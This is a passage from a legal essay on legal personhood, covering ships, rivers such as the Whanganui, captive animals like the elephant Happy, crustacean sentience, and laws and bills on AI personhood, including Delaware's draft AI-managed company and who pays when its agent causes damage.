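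*The China* (1868) is harder to explain that way. The steamship *China* was leaving New York in 1863 when it hit and sank a brig, the *Kentucky*. The *China*'s pilot was at fault, but New York law had required the ship to take him on. An employer ordinarily answers for an employee partly because he chose him, and the *China*'s owners had no such choice. Justice Swayne held the ship liable anyway, because under maritime law the claim attached to the vessel that did the damage. In 1901 the Supreme Court confirmed that a shipowner sued personally under the common law was not liable for a compulsory pilot's negligence.

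An American ship could therefore be liable when its owner was not. The procedural theory cannot explain this, because there was no claim against the owner for the arrest to secure. The owner could lose no more than the ship's value, just as a Roman master who surrendered a thieving slave lost only the slave. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, traced the liability of ships to those Roman rules. He thought the old idea of punishing the guilty thing had survived because it was useful, since a ship was often the only security available against a foreigner.

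The Supreme Court of India quotes the legal scholar Douglas Lind, who makes a similar argument about the American cases. Treating the ship as the owner's agent had failed when the owner was absent and did not know of the wrong, so judges treated the ship as the principal instead. This was a small step because sailors already spoke of ships as if they were alive.

Judges later applied the idea on land. In 1988 Detroit police caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a car he owned jointly with his wife, Tina. Michigan confiscated the car and gave her nothing for her share, although she had not known what he was doing. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the US Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four, relying on *The Palmyra* and *The Malek Adhel*. Story's reason hardly applied to Tina, who was neither abroad nor hard to find. In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence to most federal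 civil confiscations.

American courts still allow claims against ships, and *The China* remains good law, but courts do not always treat a ship as a person separate from its owner. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1960, a grain company had sued both a barge and its owner in New Orleans. A judge could transfer the case to Memphis only if the company could have sued there originally, and it could not have sued the barge there because the barge was in New Orleans at the time. The Court allowed the transfer anyway, because it would not split one dispute between two courts over the fiction that the barge was a person.

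### England looks through the ship

In 1987 the *Indian Grace* was carrying artillery shells from Sweden to India when a fire broke out in a hold. The crew threw some of the shells overboard. The Indian government sued the shipowners in Cochin for the missing shells and won a small sum. It also claimed about £2.6 million in England, arguing that the heat had ruined the rest of the cargo.

A 1982 English statute barred anyone who had won a case abroad from suing the same party again on the same claim. The Indian government argued that the parties were different, since it had sued the owners in India and a ship in England. The House of Lords rejected this argument in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998). Lord Steyn said that the idea of a ship as a defendant was "always a fiction". The fiction had once helped the English admiralty courts defend their powers against rival courts, but that rivalry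 had long since ended. For the purposes of the statute, the government was suing the owners both times, so its larger claim failed.

The government had arrested the *Indian Endurance* in England, another ship belonging to the owners of the *Indian Grace*. Since 1956 English law has let some claimants arrest a sister ship. That makes sense if the aim is to get security from the owners, but it would be very odd to punish one ship for what happened aboard another.

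English claimants lost little when the judges gave up the fiction. They can still arrest a ship, obtain security and have the ship sold. They can no longer sue twice on the same claim, but that seems fair to owners who have already defended it.

Maritime liens are harder to explain without treating the ship as a person. In 1851 the Privy Council held in *The Bold Buccleugh* that the victims of a collision could claim against a steamer even after her owners had sold her to an unaware buyer. The buyer had done nothing wrong, so it is awkward to say that the claim was really against him. One can answer that he bought a ship with a debt attached, like a house with a mortgage. But in 2006 an Australian appeal court declined to follow Lord Steyn and held that a claim against a ship does not become a claim against the owner until the owner comes to court to defend it.

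England reached the same result as *The China* by statute. For much of the nineteenth century, English law excused both the ship and her owner when a compulsory pilot caused a collision. The Pilotage Act 1913 ended this exemption from 1918 by making the owner liable for the pilot's mistakes.

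## Rivers recognised, elephants refused

In March 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Five years later New York's highest court refused to let an elephant named Happy challenge her confinement in a zoo, although nobody in the case disputed that elephants have long memories, strong emotions and some awareness of themselves. A rule that gave legal status to whatever can feel would have recognised Happy and not the river. Beyond these two cases, Kurki notes that campaigners for animals have won only limited victories, while campaigners for nature have done well in some parts of the world.

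### Stone's proposal

The modern argument for river personhood goes back to Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California. His *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. He knew this would sound absurd, and his first argument was that earlier extensions of rights had sounded absurd too. In 1875, for example, Wisconsin's highest court told a woman who wanted to practise law that nature had made her for the home. Stone thought people with rights tend to see anything without them as a thing for their own use, so they find it hard to value it for itself, and they will not grant it rights until they do.

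In 1971 some New York prisoners sued because a jailer had flushed their pet mouse, Morris, down a toilet. The judge dismissed the case with a quotation from Robert Burns. Stone treated laughter at such claims as evidence in their favour, because he suspected that people joke about them partly because they sense that the claims have some merit.

This history should make readers slower to laugh at a proposal, but it cannot show which proposals are right, since many ideas that sound absurd really are. Unlike a forest, the woman in Wisconsin could also explain what she wanted.

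Stone's practical argument is stronger. Suppose a factory poisons a stream and costs a farmer downstream $10,000. Ordinarily only the farmer can sue, and the judge counts only the farmer's loss. If preventing the pollution would cost $50,000, the factory may prefer to pay the farmer and keep polluting. The farmer also does not have to spend the compensation on the stream. Stone wanted a guardian to be able to sue in the stream's name. The judge would then count the damage to the stream itself, and the money would go towards restoring it.

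Critics could object that nobody knows what a stream wants. Stone answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water more easily than the Attorney General could tell when the United States wanted to appeal. His answer works well when someone is poisoning a stream, but it helps less when a guardian must choose between restoring native fish and keeping the trout that anglers introduced.

Stone wrote with a pending case in mind. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had sued in 1969 to stop a development in California's Mineral King Valley, but an appeals court had ruled that it had no standing to sue. The US Supreme Court agreed in 1972 by four votes to three. Justice Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley should be able to sue for its own preservation, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, an online database of laws on the rights of nature.

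### A river that owns its bed

The Whanganui runs for 290 kilometres from Mount Tongariro to the Tasman Sea. When fourteen of its chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown in 1840, Māori communities lived along the river and caught eels in its weirs. By 1891, work to clear the river for steamers had destroyed most of the weirs. In 1903 Parliament declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The government did not consult the river's iwi, or tribes, before a hydroelectric scheme began diverting water from the headwaters in 1971.

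The Whanganui iwi spent the years from 1938 to 1962 in court and lost. English law obliged them to claim title to the riverbed, although they regarded the river's bed, banks and water as an indivisible whole. The New Zealand Government's *Ruruku Whakatupua Whanganui River Deed of Settlement* (2014) summarises the agreement that settled their claims.

Parliament put the agreement into law in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The Act defines Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" that includes the river's physical and metaphysical elements, and gives it all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. The parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned now belong to Te Awa Tupua, and nobody may sell or mortgage them.

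Two people jointly hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The iwi nominate one and the government nominates the other. They speak for the river, look after its land and must act in its interests. They are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. The government agreed to pay NZ$200,000 a year for twenty years to support them and their advisers. It also put NZ$30 million into a fund, held in the river's name, for projects that improve its health. A separate NZ$80 million went to the Whanganui iwi.

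Personhood resolved a dispute here over who would own the riverbed. The Crown would not hand it to the iwi, and the iwi had never accepted that the Crown owned it, so the negotiators gave it to the river. A trust could have held the bed just as well, but the iwi also wanted the law to describe the river as they did. Their lead negotiator, Gerrard Albert, said "we consider the river an ancestor and always have", according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. The Act includes their saying "I am the River and the River is me", and the Crown acknowledges in it that the river's recognition rests on the iwi's own customary law and knowledge.

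The Act therefore recognised the river partly to serve a purpose and partly because of a relationship between a people and their ancestor. Nobody had to show that the river could do or feel anything. The Act's description of the river as "living" and "metaphysical" is compatible with believing that it can, but no power or duty in the Act depends on that belief. The river is still a difficult case for Kurki's view that a legal person must be something for which things can go well or badly. The Act avoids the difficulty by defining the river's well-being to include social, cultural and economic well-being, which is largely the well-being of people.

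### The Ganges, a lagoon and a mountain

Kelly (2020) calls the Whanganui the first river to become a legal person, though this depends on how strictly one uses the term, because Colombia's Constitutional Court had recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights a few months earlier. According to *Whanganui Personhood* (2017), New Zealand had already made a forest, Te Urewera, a legal person through a 2014 Act. Te Urewera covers 821 square miles of Tūhoe ancestral land, holds title to itself and acts through a board.

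On 20 March 2017, the day the Whanganui Act received royal assent, two judges in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons too. They relied on the cases about Hindu deities, since many Hindus worship the Ganges as a goddess, and they named three officials to act as the rivers' parents. The state government appealed. It pointed out that the rivers flow through other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no authority. It also asked who would pay if a flood drowned someone and the family sued the river. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

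The Ganges judges declared the river a legal person but left the details for later. New Zealand's Parliament devoted dozens of sections to such details, including one that protects the guardians and another that leaves the Crown with some of the liabilities for the riverbed.

Spain's Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on the Mediterranean coast, became a legal person in 2022. Fertiliser from nearby farms had fed algae that used up the oxygen in the water, and tons of dead fish had washed ashore. More than 600,000 people signed a petition for the law, which gives the lagoon rights to exist, to evolve naturally and to be protected and restored. The law also sets up committees of officials, residents and scientists. Anyone may sue in the lagoon's name, whereas on the Whanganui that role belongs to the two guardians.

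The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, and in November 2024 Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it by a majority. The judges held that Parliament could choose this way of protecting the environment. They saw no threat to human dignity, since people depend on healthy ecosystems. Judge Breitel had reasoned in much the same way in *Byrn*, leaving the choice of legal persons mostly to legislators.

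In January 2025 New Zealand's Parliament unanimously made the mountain Taranaki Maunga and its surrounding peaks a legal person called Te Kāhui Tupua. The Crown had confiscated the mountain from Māori in 1865. Local iwi choose four of the eight people who represent Te Kāhui Tupua, and the Minister of Conservation appoints the other four. Hikers can still climb the mountain. The settlement closely followed the Whanganui model, including the idea that the mountain is an ancestor.

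### Has it helped the river?

The Whanganui's guardians have less power than the words "legal person" suggest. The river does not own its water. Permits that existed before 2017 remain valid, and taking, damming or diverting the water does not require the guardians' consent. The hydroelectric scheme still diverts the headwaters under permits that run until 2039, and its operator, Genesis Energy, appoints a member of the group that writes the river's strategy. Reynecke, writing in a New Zealand law journal, calls the framework "instrumentally hollow" and argues that personhood let the government avoid the harder dispute over Māori property and sovereignty.

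That criticism is fair about water but too harsh about everything else. Officials who make decisions affecting the river under the main planning and conservation laws must now take account of its status and say in writing how they did so. The partners rebuilding Whanganui's port have adopted the four values that the Act attributes to the river. These changes in how people make decisions may or may not make the water cleaner. It would be hard to tell, because water quality also depends on farming, sewage and rainfall, and we can't observe how the river would have fared without legal personality.

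The best evidence that rights can protect a natural place comes from Ecuador, whose 2008 constitution gives rights to nature in general. In 2021 its Constitutional Court stopped mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest with many threatened species, because the mining would violate the forest's rights. The power to overrule a permit, which the court had and the Whanganui's guardians lack, probably matters more than whether a statute uses the word "person".

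### Tommy and the duty to bear duties

Tommy, a chimpanzee, lived in a cage at a trailer dealership in upstate New York. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a court to release him to a sanctuary through habeas corpus, which lets a judge make a jailer justify holding someone. Five appeal judges unanimously refused. Justice Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, accepted that chimpanzees have complex minds but held that they cannot be legal persons because they cannot bear legal duties or answer for what they do.

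Steven Wise, the group's founder, called the requirement unprecedented in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*. He thought it confused a right-holder's own duties with the duty that matches the right, which in Hohfeld's scheme belongs to somebody else. Tommy's right to liberty would have put a duty on his owner and required nothing of Tommy.

In the ruling, Peters also relied on a misprint in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defined a person as a being capable of "rights and duties". The dictionary was quoting an old treatise by John Salmond, who had written "rights or duties". The editor agreed to correct it after Wise's group pointed out the mistake in 2017.

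Babies cannot bear duties either, yet they are legal persons from birth. Peters answered this objection in a footnote, saying that humans collectively can bear duties even if some individuals cannot. But then the test depends on an individual's species rather than the individual's ability. In 2018 Judge Eugene Fahey of New York's highest court wrote that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant or a parent with dementia. He had voted not to hear Tommy's case, and now questioned whether that had been right.

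### Happy

The same group then went to court for Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. In 2005 scientists painted a white cross above her eye and put her in front of a large mirror. She repeatedly touched the mark with her trunk, becoming the first elephant known to pass this test of self-recognition. One of her companions died after a fight with other elephants, and another fell ill. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant, Patty, because the two did not get on. Her lawyers argued that confinement itself wronged an animal with such a mind, and they asked the court to send her to a sanctuary. They did not accuse the zoo of cruelty or of breaking any law.

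She lost by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore, in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* (2022), gave several reasons:

- Habeas corpus protects human liberty "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence or emotions cannot make it available.
- Personhood often goes with the capacity for duties, which animals lack. A company at least bears duties in return for its rights, and even a company cannot use habeas corpus.
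- Happy's lawyers wanted to move her from one lawful confinement to another, while the procedure normally leads to release.
- A ruling for Happy would call farming, medical research and keeping pets into question, and judges would have no clear way to decide which species came next.

DiFiore concluded that this was a matter for the legislature, citing *Byrn*. But she treated Happy as more than an object, calling animals sentient and listing New York's laws against cruelty and neglect, its rules on trusts for pets, and a law that lets divorce judges consider the best interests of a couple's dog.

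Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, replied that those laws already give animals rights without requiring anything of them. A federal statute forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles, so on Hohfeld's scheme the eagle has a right not to be captured or killed. He made the same point about infants and profoundly disabled adults, who cannot agree to any social contract. They have rights, he wrote, "simply because we, as a society, want to" grant them. He didn't think their membership in the human species answered this point, because one member of a species cannot make a contract that binds the others.

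Wilson also described how English and American judges had used habeas corpus to free slaves, and wives whose husbands had locked them up, when the law gave both groups few rights or none. Habeas corpus had therefore never been limited to people whose right to liberty the law already recognised. DiFiore called the comparison odious. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, answered that nobody was equating elephants with enslaved people. The comparison showed that judges had once heard cases from captives whom the law did not treat as full persons. She found it circular for the majority to say that humans have the right because they are human, without explaining why being human should matter.

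The dissenters were right about infants. If only those who can bear duties could have rights, newborns would have none, so the argument about duties cannot be the real reason for the result. The majority also reasoned that Happy is not human, and a rule based on being human does cover newborns. That rule is the dignity view, and a judge who holds it does not need the argument about duties.

The majority's best argument was that an ability test might harm people. Wilson seemed to want judges to consider how intelligent a captive animal was, and DiFiore pointed out that no court could apply such a test to human beings. She thought it dangerous to let judges use science to decide who deserves liberty. Wilson could reply that a test could give animals rights without taking any from people, and he never suggested that it should take any. But the history of guardianship and slavery gives some reason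 to worry about officials who rank minds.

Her argument for leaving the question to the legislature was weaker, because she admitted that courts define the scope of habeas corpus in New York, so judges could have extended it. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) urges judges to stop passing these questions to legislators and notes that legislators in Idaho and Utah have already forbidden personhood for animals and nature.

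### Colorado and Michigan

In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case on behalf of Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's habeas corpus statute refers to a "person", and the judges found no sign that legislators had meant to include animals. They said their regard for the elephants did not affect the result. Nine months later Michigan's Court of Appeals refused to order a hearing for seven chimpanzees at a small zoo in the Upper Peninsula, relying on the old common-law rule that animals are property.

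These rulings were easier to write than DiFiore's because they did not depend on whether an elephant can bear duties. They also did not depend on what elephants feel.

Much of the difference between the river and the elephant lies in what other people would have lost by each grant. The Whanganui Act preserved existing private property and permits, and the Crown had agreed to give up its part of the riverbed. Happy's lawyers wanted to take an elephant from a zoo that had broken no law, using a principle that might later apply to a farmer's pigs. Happy also had the support of some eminent philosophers, but the river was backed by a people with a treaty, a century of grievances and a place in the negotiations.

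Who decided also mattered. Legislators made the Whanganui and the Mar Menor legal persons, and both grants have lasted. When judges did the same for the Ganges, a higher court suspended their ruling within four months. In all the American animal cases, lawyers asked judges to grant personhood that legislators had not granted.

### Sandra and Estrellita

Some judges have been willing to recognise animals' rights. Sandra, an orangutan, lived alone in an enclosure at the Buenos Aires zoo. In December 2014 an Argentine criminal court sent her case to another court, remarking in its short ruling that animals should be recognised as holders of rights. In 2015 a different judge, Elena Liberatori, declared Sandra a "non-human person" and ordered the city to improve her living conditions. Liberatori later said she had wanted to tell society that animals are sentient. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in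 Florida in 2019.

In 2016 another Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. Wilson cited that case in his dissent, along with a 2017 Colombian ruling that did the same for a bear. He did not mention that Colombia's Constitutional Court had rejected the bear's claim in 2020.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court extended the rights of nature to animals in a case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita. Ana Burbano, a librarian, had kept Estrellita at home for eighteen years. Keeping wild animals is illegal in Ecuador, and in 2019 officials seized the monkey and took her to a zoo, where she died within a month. Burbano did not know Estrellita had died when she filed for habeas corpus to get her back.

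In January 2022 the judges held that wild animals have rights of their own as part of nature, which the constitution already protects. They found that both sides had violated Estrellita's rights. Burbano had kept her from living as a monkey in a forest. The officials had followed wildlife law, but the court held that they should also have considered how the move would affect Estrellita, who knew only a human home. The judges did not make animals equal to humans, and they accepted that people may eat them.

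The animals' capacity to feel mattered in both countries. Liberatori said so directly, and the Ecuadorian judges discussed sentience at length, although they based their ruling on the same constitutional text that protects forests. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) reports that the Māori politician Teanau Tuiono introduced a bill in New Zealand in February 2026 to recognise whales as legal persons. Whales are sentient and many Māori also regard them as kin, so the proposal would combine sentience with another basis for protection.

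### Crabs, octopuses and the British Parliament

British law can recognise an animal as sentient without deciding whether it is a person. European Union law required governments to pay regard to animals as sentient beings. That duty lapsed in Britain after it left the Union, and Parliament replaced it with the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The government's first draft covered only vertebrates. Ministers then asked a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, whether crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives can feel pain or pleasure.

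In 2021 the team reviewed more than 300 studies and judged each group of animals by eight criteria. Four concerned the body: whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, whether it has brain regions that combine information from different senses, whether the two are connected, and whether painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to injury. The other four concerned behaviour: whether the animal weighs a threat against a reward, tends its wounds, learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond simple habit, and seeks out painkillers when hurt.

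Robyn Crook injected a little acid into an octopus's arm and kept the animal in a chamber it had previously liked, and it avoided that chamber afterwards. Octopuses that received a local anaesthetic after the acid came to prefer the chamber where they had felt the anaesthetic's effects, while uninjured ones showed no such preference. Barry Magee and Robert Elwood let shore crabs choose between two dark shelters and gave some of them an electric shock in the one they chose. Most went back the next time, but after a second shock many switched to the other shelter. A reflex such as flinching does not easily explain this later switch.

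Birch's team found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs, which met five of the eight criteria with high confidence. The evidence for some other groups, such as shrimps, was weaker, largely because few scientists had studied them. No experiment can show directly what a crab feels. The team did not claim proof but argued that the evidence was good enough to justify protection. The government agreed and added all cephalopods and decapod crustaceans to the bill.

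This is a clear case of legislators asking about inner experience and acting on the answer, but the protection they granted was modest. A committee of experts may examine whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals' welfare, and the responsible minister must reply to Parliament within three months. The committee cannot block the policy, and nobody can sue on a lobster's behalf. An older law makes it a crime to cause a vertebrate unnecessary suffering, and the Act did not extend that law to crabs. When ministers added crabs and lobsters to the bill, they assured the fishing industry and restaurants that nothing would change for them straight away. The government did not declare boiling these animals alive unacceptable until December 2025, when it promised guidance on how to kill them instead.

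## Laws and bills on AI as a legal person

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day become legal persons, called "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Parliament was concerned that if a robot learned from experience and then hurt someone in a way nobody had foreseen, the victim might be unable to prove that any human was at fault. But a victim who sued the robot itself would recover little unless somebody had given it money or insured it.

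More than 150 experts in law, robotics, AI and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in a 2018 open letter. They argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Treating a robot like a natural person would give it claims to dignity and pay, and treating it like a company made no sense because human beings represent and direct a company. The signatories also denied that victims would have nobody to sue if robots were not legal persons, and thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do.

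Parliament reversed its position in October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for AI. It considered legal personality unnecessary because harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. The regulation it proposed started from the principle that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The reference to conscience added little to the argument, which was about finding a human or a company to pay for the harm.

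### The American exclusion laws

Four American states have passed exclusion laws, which forbid recognising AI as a legal person. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023 North Dakota changed its general definition of "person", which now "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". Under Utah's 2024 statute, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, bodies of water, plants, nonhuman animals or the weather. A 2026 Tennessee law excludes AI from the statutory meaning of "person".

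AI was probably not the main target of the first three laws, since most of the things they list are parts of nature. Utah's legislators acted while campaigners were seeking legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Supporters of these laws want to reserve personhood for human beings and the organisations they form. Advocates for nature object that the laws rule out a remedy before anyone has considered whether a particular lake needs it. A legal challenge to Utah's law is pending.

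A later legislature can override these laws, so Idaho could make a river or an AI system a legal person next year by passing another statute. For now, the laws mainly restrain judges, officials and local councils. They settle the question that Judge Breitel left to legislators in *Byrn* for whole categories at once.

These laws also deny personhood without any finding about inner experience. Idaho's list covers both chimpanzees and rocks, and legislators did not have to believe that the two are equally incapable of feeling to pass it.

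Ohio's House Bill 469, which the Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law. It would also bar anyone from treating them as conscious or self-aware in law. An AI system could not own property, marry a human or another AI system, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. The owner or user would be responsible for harm the system caused, and a developer might be liable for a defective design.

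Claggett wanted to keep AI systems from acquiring human agency in law. The bill's ban on AI marriage drew jokes, but he worried that an AI system might gain a spouse's power to make financial or medical decisions. The bill could prevent that without mentioning sentience, and its rules on property, company offices and liability would work just as well if AI systems had feelings.

The declaration is also an odd use of a statute. Legislators can decide what an AI system may own, but they cannot make it nonsentient by voting. British ministers consulted scientists before counting crabs as sentient, whereas Ohio's bill would settle the question regardless of what researchers later found. The bill's ban on personhood already gives judges the assumption they need, so the declaration would be unnecessary even if, as a defender might say, it only tells judges what to assume.

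### Delaware's AI-managed company

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks with little human supervision. Delaware, the legal home of more than two million businesses, may create a new kind of company for such agents to run.

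The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It would allow such companies only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules. No legislator had introduced the draft as of 19 November, according to Quinn, and Spotlight Delaware expected one to do so in 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

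Each AIC would have exactly one member, its owner. The member could be a human being or a Delaware business such as a corporation or limited liability company, but not another AIC. Only a business could apply to join the sandbox, however, so no individual could own an AIC directly during the trial. The member would appoint an AI agent as manager to run the AIC day to day.

Under the Delaware draft, if the member who owns an AIC dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, the membership ends automatically, and an AIC without a member must close. John Nay, who founded the company Norm Ai and is leading the project with the state, had argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevented an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. The draft instead requires the company always to have an owner, which partly meets the European experts' objection,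 but it departs from their picture of a company by letting software direct it.

A committee would decide who could take part in the trial. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. Applicants would list the state rules they wanted waived, and the agency in charge of each rule could refuse. Consumer protection and criminal law would still apply. A test could last up to 24 months, and the applicant would have to swear that it could shut the agent down.

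Before doing business, an AIC would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary test and that Delaware did not endorse it. The draft permits tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, this means an AIC could deal only with organisations, though it could still harm people who never dealt with it.

### The company and the agent

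Under this draft the legal person is the company. The AIC is "an entity distinct from the AIC's member", can sue and be sued in its own name, and owns whatever it earns. The agent owns nothing, and its owner can retrain or replace it. If the agent stops working, the owner must run the business until a new agent takes over, which must happen within 30 days. The company continues through the change, much as Dartmouth College did through changes of trustees.

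One definition in the draft counts an AI agent as a "person", but only where the draft refers to the manager, so that rules about what a person knows or does can apply to software. The company's governing agreement binds the agent, the company and the member, but only the company and the member may enforce it. In Hohfeld's terms, the agent would have legal powers, since it could commit the company to a contract, and at least nominal duties, but no claims against anybody.

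The project's supporters have blurred the distinction. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, propose to give "an autonomous system a recognizable legal identity" and write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits. Under section 81-702 of the draft, however, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

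Accounts of Argentina's 2026 company-law bill disagree on whether it gives legal personality to AI itself or only to companies that AI runs. If the company is the person, replacing the software doesn't change who owns the assets or owes the debts, but if the software were the person, deleting it would raise the question of who inherits its assets.

Utah forbids its officials to recognise personhood in AI, but an AIC is a company, so a Utah court could probably hear its case without breaking that law. Ohio's bill goes further, because its ban on AI managers would forbid the arrangement that Delaware wants to test.

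### A purpose with consequences

Unlike the founder of an ordinary Delaware corporation, an AIC's founder would have to file a "reasonably detailed description" of the company's business, and the company would have power to act only within that description. It could choose any lawful business except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but added that he did not think any company would do that.

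This revives part of the old ultra vires doctrine. As in *Ashbury*, outsiders are assumed to know what the company has filed. But the draft does not make a contract outside the purpose void, so a contractor in Riche's position might still enforce his. Instead, the owner can become liable for the company's debts. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General may also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that acts outside its purpose, breaks the law, lacks enough capital or has had no agent for 30 days. The court may choose a milder remedy.

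The limit is weaker than it looks because the owner can rewrite the statement of purpose at any time by filing an amendment. During the trial, the official who runs the sandbox could still shut down an AIC for going beyond its approved application, but that safeguard would disappear if Delaware later made AICs permanent.

### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or meant to do. A seller who knows that a boiler is dangerous is in a worse legal position than one who does not. American courts usually attribute employees' knowledge and intent to their company, but an AIC might have no employees.

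Section 81-103 fills the gap with two presumptions. The first is that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The second is that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human being would have foreseen. Because of these presumptions, nobody has to show that the software has beliefs, wishes or anything else resembling a mind.

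The presumption about knowledge is very broad. Suppose an agent that manages an office building's water pipes opens a valve on a freezing night. The company is presumed to know about the danger if the agent's training data included a manual warning that such valves crack in the cold, or if the agent could have worked out the danger from basic physics. The law does not normally treat a plumber as knowing everything she could have worked out. Because a capable AI model can work out a great deal, the company might be presumed to know almost anything relevant.

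Ordinarily, if a prudent person would have foreseen some damage, that helps to prove carelessness. Under the presumption about intent, it would count as evidence that the agent meant to cause the damage. That would help a victim who has to prove intent, but insurance policies often exclude harm that the insured intended, so the victim might win more easily and then find that the insurer will not pay.

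The company can probably rebut both presumptions. The draft uses "deemed" for what outsiders know from official filings but "presumed" for what the agent knows, and "presumed" normally allows contrary evidence. The draft also requires the agent to document every action, and those records might provide such evidence. The presumptions do not cover the owner, so a claimant would have to prove separately what the owner knew.

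### Who pays for the flood

Suppose Heron Holdings, a Delaware limited liability company, is the sole member of Heron AIC, which runs the heating and water systems of office buildings. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $250,000. The agent opens the wrong valve, causing $2 million in water damage to a printing works next door. The printer had no contract with either company. Heron AIC has no insurance and no other debts, and a court holds it liable for the whole loss.

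In the simplest case, Heron AIC had $600,000 in cash before the accident, which was enough for a business of its kind, so it was adequately capitalised when the agent opened the valve. It pays the printer $600,000. Section 81-303 protects Heron Holdings from liability for the rest, so the printer loses $1.4 million, even if it can show that the AIC was merely its owner's instrument or agent.

But Section 81-402 requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", which means assets must exceed liabilities by more than the minimum capital. After the flood, Heron AIC owes $2 million and has $600,000, so Heron Holdings would have to add more than $1.65 million. Section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. On this reading, the printer recovers in full, and limited liability gives Heron Holdings almost no protection.

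The drafters can hardly have meant that, since Zeberkiewicz has described the shield as the main incentive to take part. Section 81-303 also protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A judge might read the duty to add money as covering only shortfalls that existed before the accident, but the text contains no such limit. Anyone thinking of forming an AIC would want this question settled first.

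In the second case, Heron AIC had only $100,000 when the agent opened the valve. Heron Holdings was already at least $150,000 behind on its duty to fund the company, and the printer can enforce that much on either reading. Heron Holdings has also lost its special protection, but to hold it liable, the printer must still persuade a court that the AIC was its owner's instrument or agent. If the court is not persuaded, the printer may recover only $250,000.

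Finally, suppose Heron AIC had its $600,000, but its statement of purpose covered only heating and the agent had begun to manage water pipes too. The owner, Heron Holdings, would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent was managing the pipes, even though Heron AIC was adequately capitalised.

| Heron AIC's position | The AIC's own money | Heron Holdings pays | The printer loses |
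|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately capitalised, duty to add money read narrowly | $600,000 | nothing | $1.4 million |
| Adequately capitalised, duty read broadly | $600,000 | $1.4 million, through the AIC | nothing |
| Undercapitalised | $100,000 | between $150,000 and $1.9 million | up to $1.75 million |
| Outside its purpose, as the owner knew | $600,000 | $1.4 million | nothing |

The last column assumes that Heron Holdings has the money. Heron is itself a limited liability company, so its owners would not normally have to pay its debts. The draft requires applicants to prove that they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but the printer's claim might arrive two years later.

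An AIC would also have some entity shielding. If Heron Holdings borrowed money for another business and could not repay it, its creditor could take Heron AIC's distributions or have a court sell the ownership interest, but could not seize the AIC's cash. This protection fails if Heron Holdings goes bankrupt, which is when it is most needed. Heron Holdings would then stop being the member, and Heron AIC would have to close even if its own business were doing well. Heron AIC's creditors would still be paid before its owner, but the value of keeping the business running would be lost.

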